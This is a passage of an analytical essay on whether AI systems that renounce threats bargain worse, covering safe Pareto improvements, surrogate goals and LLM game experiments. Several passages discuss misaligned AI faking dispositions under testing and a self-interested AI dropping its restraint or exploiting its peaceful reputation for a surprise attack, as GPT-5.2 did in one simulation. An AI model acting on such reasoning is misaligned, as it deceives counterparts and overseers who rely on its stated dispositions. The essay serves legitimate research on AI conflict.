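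A secret ballot protects voters in a similar way. Nobody can usefully threaten a voter who cannot prove how he voted, although such a voter also cannot easily sell his vote. These devices leave the robber or the bully no worse off than if he had made no threat, so an agent that has renounced harm can use them.

Another defence is to be unable to receive the threat or negotiate over it. A kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot reach the victim's family. If trade delegates have authority to discuss only cheese and cars, the other side gains little by threatening to raise a tariff on something else. These defences also have to be in place before the other side commits to its threat.

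Firm refusal may also provoke retaliation. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann notes that people who profit from threats may punish an agent for making itself immune, to discourage others from doing the same. He doesn't consider this a decisive objection, and it applies mainly to threateners who expect to meet many more targets.

### Restraint only toward the restrained

An agent could also give up threats only against counterparts that have given them up too. It would get 50 from each of these counterparts. Against armed counterparts, it would act like any other armed agent and expect 50 − 90*q*, where *q* is the chance of a breakdown.

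Armed agents get 60 from anyone who is restrained unconditionally, but they have to risk a fight with conditionally restrained agents. Let *u* be the share of counterparts that are unconditionally restrained and *c* the share that are conditionally restrained. Conditional restraint is better than being armed when:

90*q* × *c* > 10 × *u*

If *q* is 20%, this holds as long as conditionally restrained agents are more than five ninths as common as unconditionally restrained ones. If nobody is unconditionally restrained, an agent loses nothing by adopting conditional restraint instead of staying armed. But it also does no better against armed counterparts. It expects 32 from each of them, while an unconditionally restrained agent that avoided every breakdown would get 40.

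It is hard to tell which agents are restrained. An agent's record may not help, because an agent whose threats always succeed never has to carry them out. Computer programs might solve this by reading each other's instructions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, but a player who defects alone gets 4. Each player tells its program to cooperate if the other program has exactly the same instruction and to defect otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by changing its instruction. However, two equally peaceful programs would fail this test if their instructions were worded differently.

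### Making attacks less profitable

A restrained agent gets worse terms only because an attack would hurt it more than the attacker, so anything that closes this gap restores an even split:

| Change | Loss to the victim | Loss to the attacker | Restrained agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Insurance pays the victim 20 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| A court fines the attacker 20 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
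| The attacker pays the victim 10 in damages | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Damages need to be only half as large as a fine because they help the victim as well as hurting the attacker. These figures leave out insurance premiums and legal fees, and they assume that payment is certain. If the attacker has only a one-in-four chance of paying, damages would need to be 40.

An outside option can also help if it is worth more than the 40 the agent would otherwise get. If the agent can get 45 from another partner, and the counterpart cannot attack it after it leaves, the counterpart has to offer at least 45 to keep it. An agent with a good alternative may let talks fail more often, but it loses less when they fail.

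Insurance and outside options are easier to verify than a disposition. The agent can show the counterpart a policy or a written offer, much as Schelling says a person can use audited books to prove what he earns.

Third-party enforcement can replace the agent's own power to punish, as arbitration did for Canadian public employees. An agent that has given up threats can still bring any lawsuit that is worth its cost. When a lawsuit isn't worth its cost, the agent needs a public prosecutor or regulator who would act without being asked. Hiring an enforcer would still be a threat, because the agent would be the one deciding to punish.

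Courts also help a restrained agent make promises. Schelling observed that a corporation's "right" to be sued is useful because people will lend to it or sign contracts with it only if they can hold it to its word.

But a court can enforce only what it can observe. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check by watching what the parties do, and argues that outside enforcement is close to impossible without such checks. A court can see that one side attacked the other, but if the victim gave in to an unspoken threat, it can see only the unequal deal that resulted.

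### Keeping the demands but removing the damage

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. They can do this by making the same demands as before but replacing the fight that follows a failure to agree with something less harmful.

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can send troops to demand the desert or keep them at home for defence. If only one country demands the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they get 1 each. If both do, they fight a war and get −3 each. The countries don't know how their commissions will decide, so they cannot tell whether any fixed division would be better for both.

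The countries can still agree to send their leaders without troops. If both leaders demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. But the countries tell their commissions to treat this outcome as if it were worth −3, the same as a war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will choose the same way. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Each country gives these instructions only if the other does, since otherwise one could send troops against an undefended neighbour.

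We can apply this to the bargain over 100. Two armed agents expect 50 − 90*q* each, because they lose 40 each when the talks fail. Suppose they agree that after a failure neither will attack and both will go home with nothing, but that their negotiators will bargain as if failure still meant −40. The talks fail as often as before, and each agent now expects:

50 × (1 − *q*) + 0 × *q* = 50 − 50*q*

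If *q* is 20%, this raises each agent's expected payoff from 32 to 40. The split doesn't change, because the negotiators still treat failure as equally bad for both sides.

For the same reason, a safe Pareto improvement cannot restore leverage that an agent has already lost. If only the counterpart can threaten, the negotiators treat failure as worth −10 to the counterpart and −30 to the agent, so the split stays at 60–40. To keep an even split, the agent must remain willing to carry out threats against counterparts who refuse the arrangement, and restrain itself only toward those who take part.

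The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, published its plans for studying these arrangements in April 2026. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that could each bind a successor to demand 60% of something before seeing that the other has done the same. Each could promise to back down if the demands turned out to be incompatible. But it might not make that promise, for fear that the other would see it and demand more.

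Neither side has to back down in a safe Pareto improvement. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the talks fail, they will fight for control without the device. They would still fight, but both prefer that to the device being set off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this method renegotiation, because the programs first work out where their original strategies would lead and then replace a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both.

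### Why a party might refuse

When failure does less harm, people may take more risks. In the earlier example, each side could secretly bind itself to attack unless it got 60. Each did so one time in nine and expected 48.9. If they replaced the fight with a payoff of 0 and kept binding themselves just as often, each would expect 49.4. But if they adjusted to the milder outcome, they would bind themselves one time in five. Their demands would clash about three times as often, and each would expect only 48, which is less than they expected when a clash meant a fight.

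DiGiovanni therefore expects counterparts to take part only if doing so won't encourage higher demands. He describes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part. An agent that always demands 60% meets the first condition but fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known there would be no safe substitute for conflict. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

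A party might also refuse because it expects those who stay out to bargain harder against anyone willing to join. Even if everyone is willing, they may prefer different substitutes and have to bargain over which to use. The 2024 paper on program games gives conditions under which every agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. DiGiovanni notes that this result assumes agents can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances and don't expect those who stay out to punish them. One of the paper's algorithms also needs repair because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which other agents could exploit.

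It is especially hard to verify that people are treating a harmless clash as if it were a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid the pretence in an example about two countries that claim the same seaway. Each country writes down whether it would send its navy or only make an announcement, and they reveal their choices together. They have agreed in advance on a lottery over real actions for each pair of choices:

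| Choices | Original payoffs | Average payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One sends its navy | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. In the last row, Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5, but their rule gives −4. Because the same rule applies to every payoff, the countries have the same reasons as before to choose one option over the other, and nobody has to pretend anything. They still fight in half the cases where both choose the navy, but an observer can check that they ran the lottery and followed its result.

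Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a way to turn all of the damage into a payment. In the bargain over 100, the two sides would agree that if their talks failed, they would split the 100 evenly anyway but each pay 90 to an outsider. Failure would still leave each side with −40, so neither would have any reason to bargain differently. They would sell the right to these payments before the talks began. If the outsider thought the talks had a 20% chance of failing, the right would be worth:

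0.2 × 180 = 36

Each side would receive 18 from the sale on top of the 32 it expected from the talks, for a total of 50. The outsider must have no way to influence the talks, since it profits if they fail. The two sides must also make no other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making failure more likely.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested simpler methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements available much more often. It also tended to make choosing among the improvements harder, because payments gave the players something else to bargain over.

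### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal, unlike most safe Pareto improvements, can help an agent that has already given up every threat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Baumann imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, also comes to care strongly that no one makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, she survives. Such spheres hardly ever occur otherwise, so her new goal doesn't interfere with the rest of her life.

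In the bargain over 100, a restrained agent with a perfect surrogate goal would still get only 40 from an armed counterpart. But if the talks failed, it would get 0 instead of −30, because the attack would do no real harm. If the chance of a breakdown is *r*, the agent's expected payoff would be 40 − 40*r* instead of 40 − 70*r*. If restraint didn't change *r*, restraint with the surrogate goal would be better than being armed when *r* was above 20%. Without the surrogate goal, *r* would have to be above 50%.

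The surrogate must be at least as good a target for the counterpart as the original. If threats against the surrogate take more resources to carry out, the counterpart will keep threatening what the agent cares about. If they take far fewer, the agent will attract more threats or get worse terms. DiGiovanni suggests making the agent as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an ordinary threat that would take the counterpart very slightly more resources to carry out. This gives the counterpart a small reason to switch targets and almost no reason to change its demands.

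The agent may not know what each threat would cost the counterpart, so it cannot always get this balance right. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, estimates the gain and the loss from a surrogate goal as:

Gain: chance that the threat is carried out × harm × chance that the surrogate is the cheaper target

Loss: half the average saving to the threatener × credibility of the threat

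Suppose that the harm is 30, the counterpart carries out its threat 10% of the time, and targeting the surrogate reduces the counterpart's own losses half the time. The agent then gains 1.5 from the surrogate goal. If the reduction is 4 in those cases and zero otherwise, it averages 2, and the agent loses 1 when the threat is fully credible. If the reduction is 8 in those cases, the agent loses 2, which is more than it gains, so it would do better without the surrogate goal.

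The counterpart also has to believe that the agent has the new goal. Baumann notes that once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a reason to hide this, because people who find out may threaten to create one. Announcing the change is therefore easier before she makes it. AI systems might let others inspect their goals, or their developers could give them a surrogate goal from the start.

### Tests in language models

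In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published the first experiments on surrogate goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wanted language models to treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with both kinds of threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to pay for damaging rumours about his business in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version.

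The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal and asked the model to adopt it. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses. In the third, the model checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. That conversation did not show that the original threat was harmless, so the model had no reason to take it less seriously. The fourth method was the same as the third, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

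For each scenario, they sampled 20 responses and measured how often the model gave in. They then compared its responses to surrogate threats with its normal responses to ordinary ones. They also tested the models on 1,216 other scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to see whether the new goal affected unrelated decisions:

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in unrelated decisions |
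|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the others | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The prompt changed unrelated decisions by more than 10% when the models answered without reasoning first. It also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on general tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's performance on these tests was unaffected. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on them. The researchers favoured the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

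The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (1106-preview) and Claude 3 Opus, were old by the time the results appeared. The researchers did their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024. Newer models may not have some of the same difficulties. For example, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The researchers also had to adjust the models' normal behaviour before running the tests. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, so matching their responses to the two kinds of threat would have been trivial. Models also often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers therefore told them to ignore threats that did them no harm and to give in to highly effective ones. The results show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but not how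 often it would give in without such instructions.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested only the target's side of the bargain, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. They also let the target respond only by giving in or refusing. A business facing a negative advertising campaign could answer with advertisements of its own, but it is not clear what the equivalent response would be to a rival who burns money.

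## Does the objection give an AI system reason to drop its restraint?

Surrogate goals and similar remedies rely on someone else choosing an AI system's dispositions. A more capable system might be able to change its own dispositions or choose its successor's, and it may want to if restraint gets it worse terms. That would be a problem for people who hope to make AI systems avoid conflict even when training has gone wrong in other ways.

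### Restraint as a backup plan

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden asks what people should want if they fail to give powerful AI systems the goals they intended. Such systems are called misaligned. He argues that some misaligned systems would still be better than others, and lists dispositions that might improve their dealings with humans, with each other and even with distant civilizations:

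- They have no spite.
- They get less and less value from each extra unit of resources.
- They reason about decisions in a way that favours cooperation.
- They have "porous" values, which presumably means values that those of others can influence.

Some of these dispositions would have effects similar to those of threat restraint, which is not on the list. For example, an AI that values resources by their square root would prefer a certain 30 units to an even chance of 100 or nothing. An AI that values every unit equally would take the gamble and be more willing to risk a fight.

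Finnveden thinks developers might instil some of these dispositions even if they cannot make an AI reliably accept correction. He suggests studying how training data and methods shape a model's character. But nobody can safely rehearse a situation in which humans have lost control, so a disposition that shows up in tests may not last. As a last resort, developers could train several models and deploy the one that does best in tests, though a model that knew what they were looking for might fake the desired dispositions.

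Macé and colleagues focus on spite because agents generally try to protect their preferences, so a change in what an AI wants is more likely to last than a change in how it behaves. The same distinction matters for restraint. An AI that wants never to carry out threats would lose something it cares about by dropping its restraint, and better terms might not make up for that. An AI that avoids carrying out threats only because this has served its other goals will stop when carrying them out serves those goals better. The objection applies mainly to this second, self-interested kind of AI.

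Training could also remove restraint without the AI considering the objection. Macé and colleagues point out that spite can work as a commitment device. If other agents in training can tell that an AI is spiteful, they may give in to it more often, and training will then reward the spite. Training can also reward harm directly if it selects whichever agent scores highest relative to the others. Training may also fail to remove harsh punishments, because a threat that keeps everyone cooperating is never carried out, so the AI never loses reward by carrying it out. To reduce these pressures, Macé and colleagues suggest judging agents by their absolute scores and replacing zero-sum games.

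### Would counterparts respond to the change?

Macé and colleagues have three replies to the worry that a less spiteful AI will get worse deals. The first two, discussed earlier, are that other agents may know too little about its preferences to react, or may already have fixed their own commitments. The third is that developers' efforts to reduce spite probably matter most when alignment fails. The AI that gets worse deals is then a misaligned one, so people have less reason to mind. On balance, Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

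If everyone knows that an AI is restrained, the first reply no longer applies. The second still holds against a counterpart that has committed to demanding 60 out of 100 from everybody, since it would also demand 60 from an AI that carries out threats. But a counterpart could just as firmly commit to demanding 50 from agents that would retaliate and 60 from those that wouldn't, and a restrained AI would do worse because of that commitment.

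The third reply is that a misaligned AI may get worse deals, but that this matters less to us. That may reassure people, but an AI that cared about its own share would still have a reason to drop its restraint.

### Programs that can read each other

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) centers on commitments that depend on what the other side is like. In the model, two AI agents each choose a program that determines what to demand and what to do if the talks fail, and each program can take account of the other. Before choosing, an agent can make partial commitments, find out what the other has committed to, or deliberately avoid finding out. Bargaining starts once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It includes only two agents, so it leaves out reputation.

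In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove the other program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two disagree. A dove would get nothing from this program. But a restrained AI whose program provably rejects anything below half would get 50, even though it would never fight.

DiGiovanni also explains why agents with such advanced commitments might still make incompatible demands. Suppose Bob demands 60, and each side loses 40 if their demands clash. If the chance of a clash is *p*, Bob expects:

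60 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 60 − 100*p*

Bob could add a clause that lowers his demand to 40 whenever their demands clash. If Alice ignored the clause and never demanded more than 60, his expected payoff would rise to 60 − 20*p*. But Alice has a reason to write a program that demands more from anyone with such a clause. If Bob's clause lets him go as low as 10 and she demands 90, he gets 10. He would then do better without the clause unless *p* was above one half.

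Bob has a similar problem if he looks at Alice's program before choosing his own. She may take his looking as a sign that he will adapt to whatever she demands, and so demand more. The two also can't rely on reasoning alike, because they may model the situation differently even if they share the same decision theory.

Bob's clause makes him yield, but an AI can renounce harm without adding such a clause. If others can read its program, it could also prove that it would still refuse a bad offer, bring a worthwhile lawsuit or defend itself. The nurses, unions and law firms discussed earlier had no such way to show which powers they still had. Verification might therefore make restraint less of a disadvantage for an AI than for people. But it would also expose any weakness, such as a rule of accepting every offer that is better than being attacked.

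DiGiovanni warns against treating phrases such as "bargaining power" as explanations. Saying that a restrained AI gets worse terms because it has lost bargaining power doesn't explain why anyone would demand more from it. To explain that, we need to know what the counterpart expects the AI to do and why that expectation makes a larger demand worthwhile. A larger demand benefits the counterpart only if the AI will accept it. DiGiovanni adds that measures against conflict don't always reduce an agent's bargaining power, and gives safe Pareto improvements as an example.

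He also doubts that advanced AI systems will predict each other well. An agent that waits to learn its counterpart's plans may end up with a worse deal, so each has a reason to commit while still uncertain. How an agent behaved in minor disputes may also be a poor guide to how it will behave in a major one. This strengthens the case for restraint, because restraint helps most when armed agents misjudge each other.

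### What could a counterpart verify?

Restraint is hard to prove outside a formal model. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That commitment is narrower than never carrying out any threat, but proving it raises many of the same difficulties.

Making a sacrifice to show good intentions doesn't work well, because an aggressive state will make the same sacrifice. It gains even more than a restrained state from being thought harmless, since it avoids an early attack and can exploit its advantage later. A deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks its word is more promising, but the deposit would have to be worth more than the state could gain by breaking its word. Intentions can also change, especially once an agent has become much more powerful.

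A state could instead build AI systems that refuse to help attack others. Rivals would then have to verify that every known system would refuse and that there were no secret ones. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the usual training for refusal. Even a system that always refused might help build a successor that didn't. A self-interested AI would face the same doubts if it tried to prove its own restraint.

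These difficulties also weaken the objection, because it is strongest when counterparts are certain of the agent's restraint. Patell and Guest observe that reassurance may not need certainty, since a rival may hold back as long as it thinks an attack is unlikely enough.

Suppose a rival would lose 20 by striking first, and 100 if it waited and the AI turned out to be aggressive. It strikes if it thinks the chance of aggression is above 20%. Now suppose the same doubt affects the bargain used throughout, with 100 to share, harm of 30 and an own cost of 10. If an armed counterpart thinks there is a chance *p* that the AI would carry out a threat, Nash's method gives the AI:

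40 + 10*p*

Lowering the rival's estimate from 30% to 10% reduces the AI's share from 43 to 41 and prevents the strike. Lowering it from 10% to zero would reduce the AI's share by another 1 without making it any safer from this rival. An AI that wants to be left alone may therefore do best if its rival mostly trusts its restraint but isn't certain of it.

### Do language models exploit restrained opponents?

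The clearest case of exploitation comes from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Some crises had a deadline and others were open-ended. Leaving out games in which a model played itself, the results were:

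| Model | Open-ended: won–lost | With a deadline: won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then showed it. It lost all four games, although it had the stronger nuclear arsenal. Its opponents escalated because they believed it would not respond aggressively. Payne writes that it earned credibility for passivity and "was bullied accordingly".

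This supports the objection, but GPT-5.2 was not quite an agent that never makes threats. In its private notes from one game, Claude described GPT-5.2 as a bluffer that had twice made nuclear signals and then done less than they implied. Opponents may have learned as much from its empty threats as from its restraint. The scoring also favoured aggression, because Payne counted who won and not how much damage the conflict did, so a model could win after using nuclear weapons. The results therefore don't show whether restraint would have avoided enough damage to make up for its disadvantages.

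Threats did not work well for the other models either. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. If armed AI systems usually answer threats with escalation, breakdowns between them will be common, and an AI that avoids breakdowns has more to gain.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, also found frequent conflict. In each round, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Attacking a peaceful opponent was the best outcome for the attacker, and mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Chupilkin ran 80 games in each of four versions:

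| Version | Games that ended in conflict |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |

These rates are far above the 11% at which restraint starts to benefit the agent in the earlier bargain if it prevents every breakdown. But the figures aren't comparable, because a player that attacks first here gains from the attack itself. It isn't carrying out a threat, so threat restraint wouldn't stop it. The messages are more relevant because they cut conflict by about a third although they weren't binding, and a restrained AI could send them too.

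Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in an earlier study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next phase. OpenAI's models cooperated often, which proved disastrous in hostile populations, and they died out in one tournament. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents. But Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was even more cooperative than OpenAI's model and still outperformed it.

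A restrained AI need not cooperate with everyone in this game. Against an opponent that keeps defecting, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so it can say that it will defect as a warning rather than a threat. If it keeps cooperating with such an opponent, it also gives up defecting in its own interest, which restraint from threats does not require.

### Fewer failures or better terms?

Negotiation experiments show more clearly what an agreeable AI gains and loses. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job and the price of a chair. Another model rated how warm and dominant each set of instructions was.

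Warm agents reached deals more often but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more. A restrained agent faces the same trade-off. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where sides could trade one issue against another, warm agents earned more overall because the extra deals outweighed the worse terms. When a negotiation failed, they lost only the deal, since nobody could attack.

Warm agents also don't have to accept poor terms. The instructions that did best overall told the agent to prepare thoroughly and not to reveal its plans to its counterpart. That agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and it ranked above 93% of agents for the value it claimed and above 97% for how satisfied its counterparts were.

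In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of the model Gemma3-12B bargain over road space, one representing self-driving vehicles and the other human drivers. They told each copy either to get as much as possible or to seek a fair division, and changed one side's instruction at a time. The copies had five rounds to make compatible claims, and each round of delay reduced the value of the outcome by 10%. If they failed, each side received a share in proportion to its traffic.

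Across 1,080 trials, the agents agreed about 31% of the time when both were aggressive and almost always when both were fair. They agreed about 63% of the time when only the agent for human drivers was fair, and more often than that when only the agent for self-driving vehicles was fair.

Agreement rates alone don't tell us whether the aggressive side exploited the fair one, but we can estimate how much the fair side could afford to concede. Suppose traffic is equal and every agreement comes in the first round. An agent that fails to agree then gets half the road after four rounds of delay, worth about 33 out of 100. If two aggressive agents split the road evenly whenever they agree, each expects:

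0.31 × 50 + 0.69 × 33 ≈ 38

A fair agent that agrees with an aggressive one 63% of the time would also expect 38 if it got about 41 from each agreement. It could therefore give up to 9 of its 50 and still do at least as well as an aggressive agent.

Telling an agent to be tough doesn't always get it better terms. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded goods for volunteers, who first described how they wanted their agents to negotiate. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what people paid, and that the quality of the model mattered more.

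Knowing about a counterpart may not help an AI much either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some negotiating agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this information but did not reliably use it to get better terms, and their agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Such a counterpart might know that an AI was restrained and still fail to take advantage. But Payne's models did exploit what they learned about each other, and more capable negotiators probably will too.

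None of these experiments tests restraint that is lasting and known to the counterpart. In the negotiation and driving studies, people told each agent what attitude to take, and the counterpart had to infer it from what the agent said and did. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 behaved cautiously until a deadline approached, then became highly aggressive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers vary even when nothing relevant changes. It put thousands of questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each, with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. A counterpart that has seen such a model hold back several times cannot be certain that it will do so again.

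### Keep it, drop it openly or drop it secretly

A self-interested AI that is known to be restrained has three choices. In the bargain with 100 to share, its results against an armed counterpart would be as follows, where *q* is the chance of a breakdown between two armed agents and *r* is the chance if the AI is restrained:

| Choice | If they agree | If the talks fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
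| Keep restraint | 40 | −30 | 40 − 70*r* |
| Drop it openly and be believed | 50 | −40 | 50 − 90*q* |
| Drop it secretly and make no threats | 40 | −30 | 40 − 70*r* |

An AI that secretly drops its restraint gains no leverage, because the counterpart still makes the offers it would make to a restrained agent. To get better terms, the AI has to make a threat, and at first nobody will believe it. If the counterpart refuses and both sides attack, the AI gets −40 instead of the 40 it could have had.

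That attack may convince the counterpart, which would then offer 50. If the two never fought again, the AI would need eight more bargains to recover its loss. If *q* were 5% and restraint would have prevented all breakdowns, the AI would gain only 5.5 per bargain and need 15 bargains. If *q* were 1/9 or more, it would never recover the loss. The AI would also have to take the same loss again to convince each counterpart that hadn't seen or heard of the attack.

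The AI could instead use its reputation to launch a surprise attack. In one of Payne's deadline games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 won by attacking, not by getting Gemini to yield to a threat. Like the attacks in Chupilkin's games, this one did not carry out a threat, so an AI could plan a similar attack without dropping its restraint. But other agents that saw such an attack would have less reason to trust any AI that seemed peaceful.

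Announcing that it has dropped its restraint helps an AI only if others believe the announcement. Any restrained AI that wanted better terms could say the same thing, so without proof others would have little reason to believe its threats. Proof would improve its terms at once, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack first. A rival that would strike if it thought the chance of aggression was above 20% may decide not to wait. The AI would also have shown that its dispositions can change, which would make it harder to convince others if it later wanted to become restrained again.

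An AI that could prove it had dropped its restraint could probably also prove that it would refuse any offer below 50. As explained earlier, an AI that has renounced only harm can use that commitment to get 50 from an armed counterpart that has not already bound itself to demand more. It would get the same 50 by arming itself, but would then lose 40 instead of 30 if the talks failed. If breakdowns are equally likely either way, committing to refuse is the better choice against armed counterparts. Arming itself would still get the AI an extra 10 from counterparts that cannot hit back and have not made a similar commitment to refuse.
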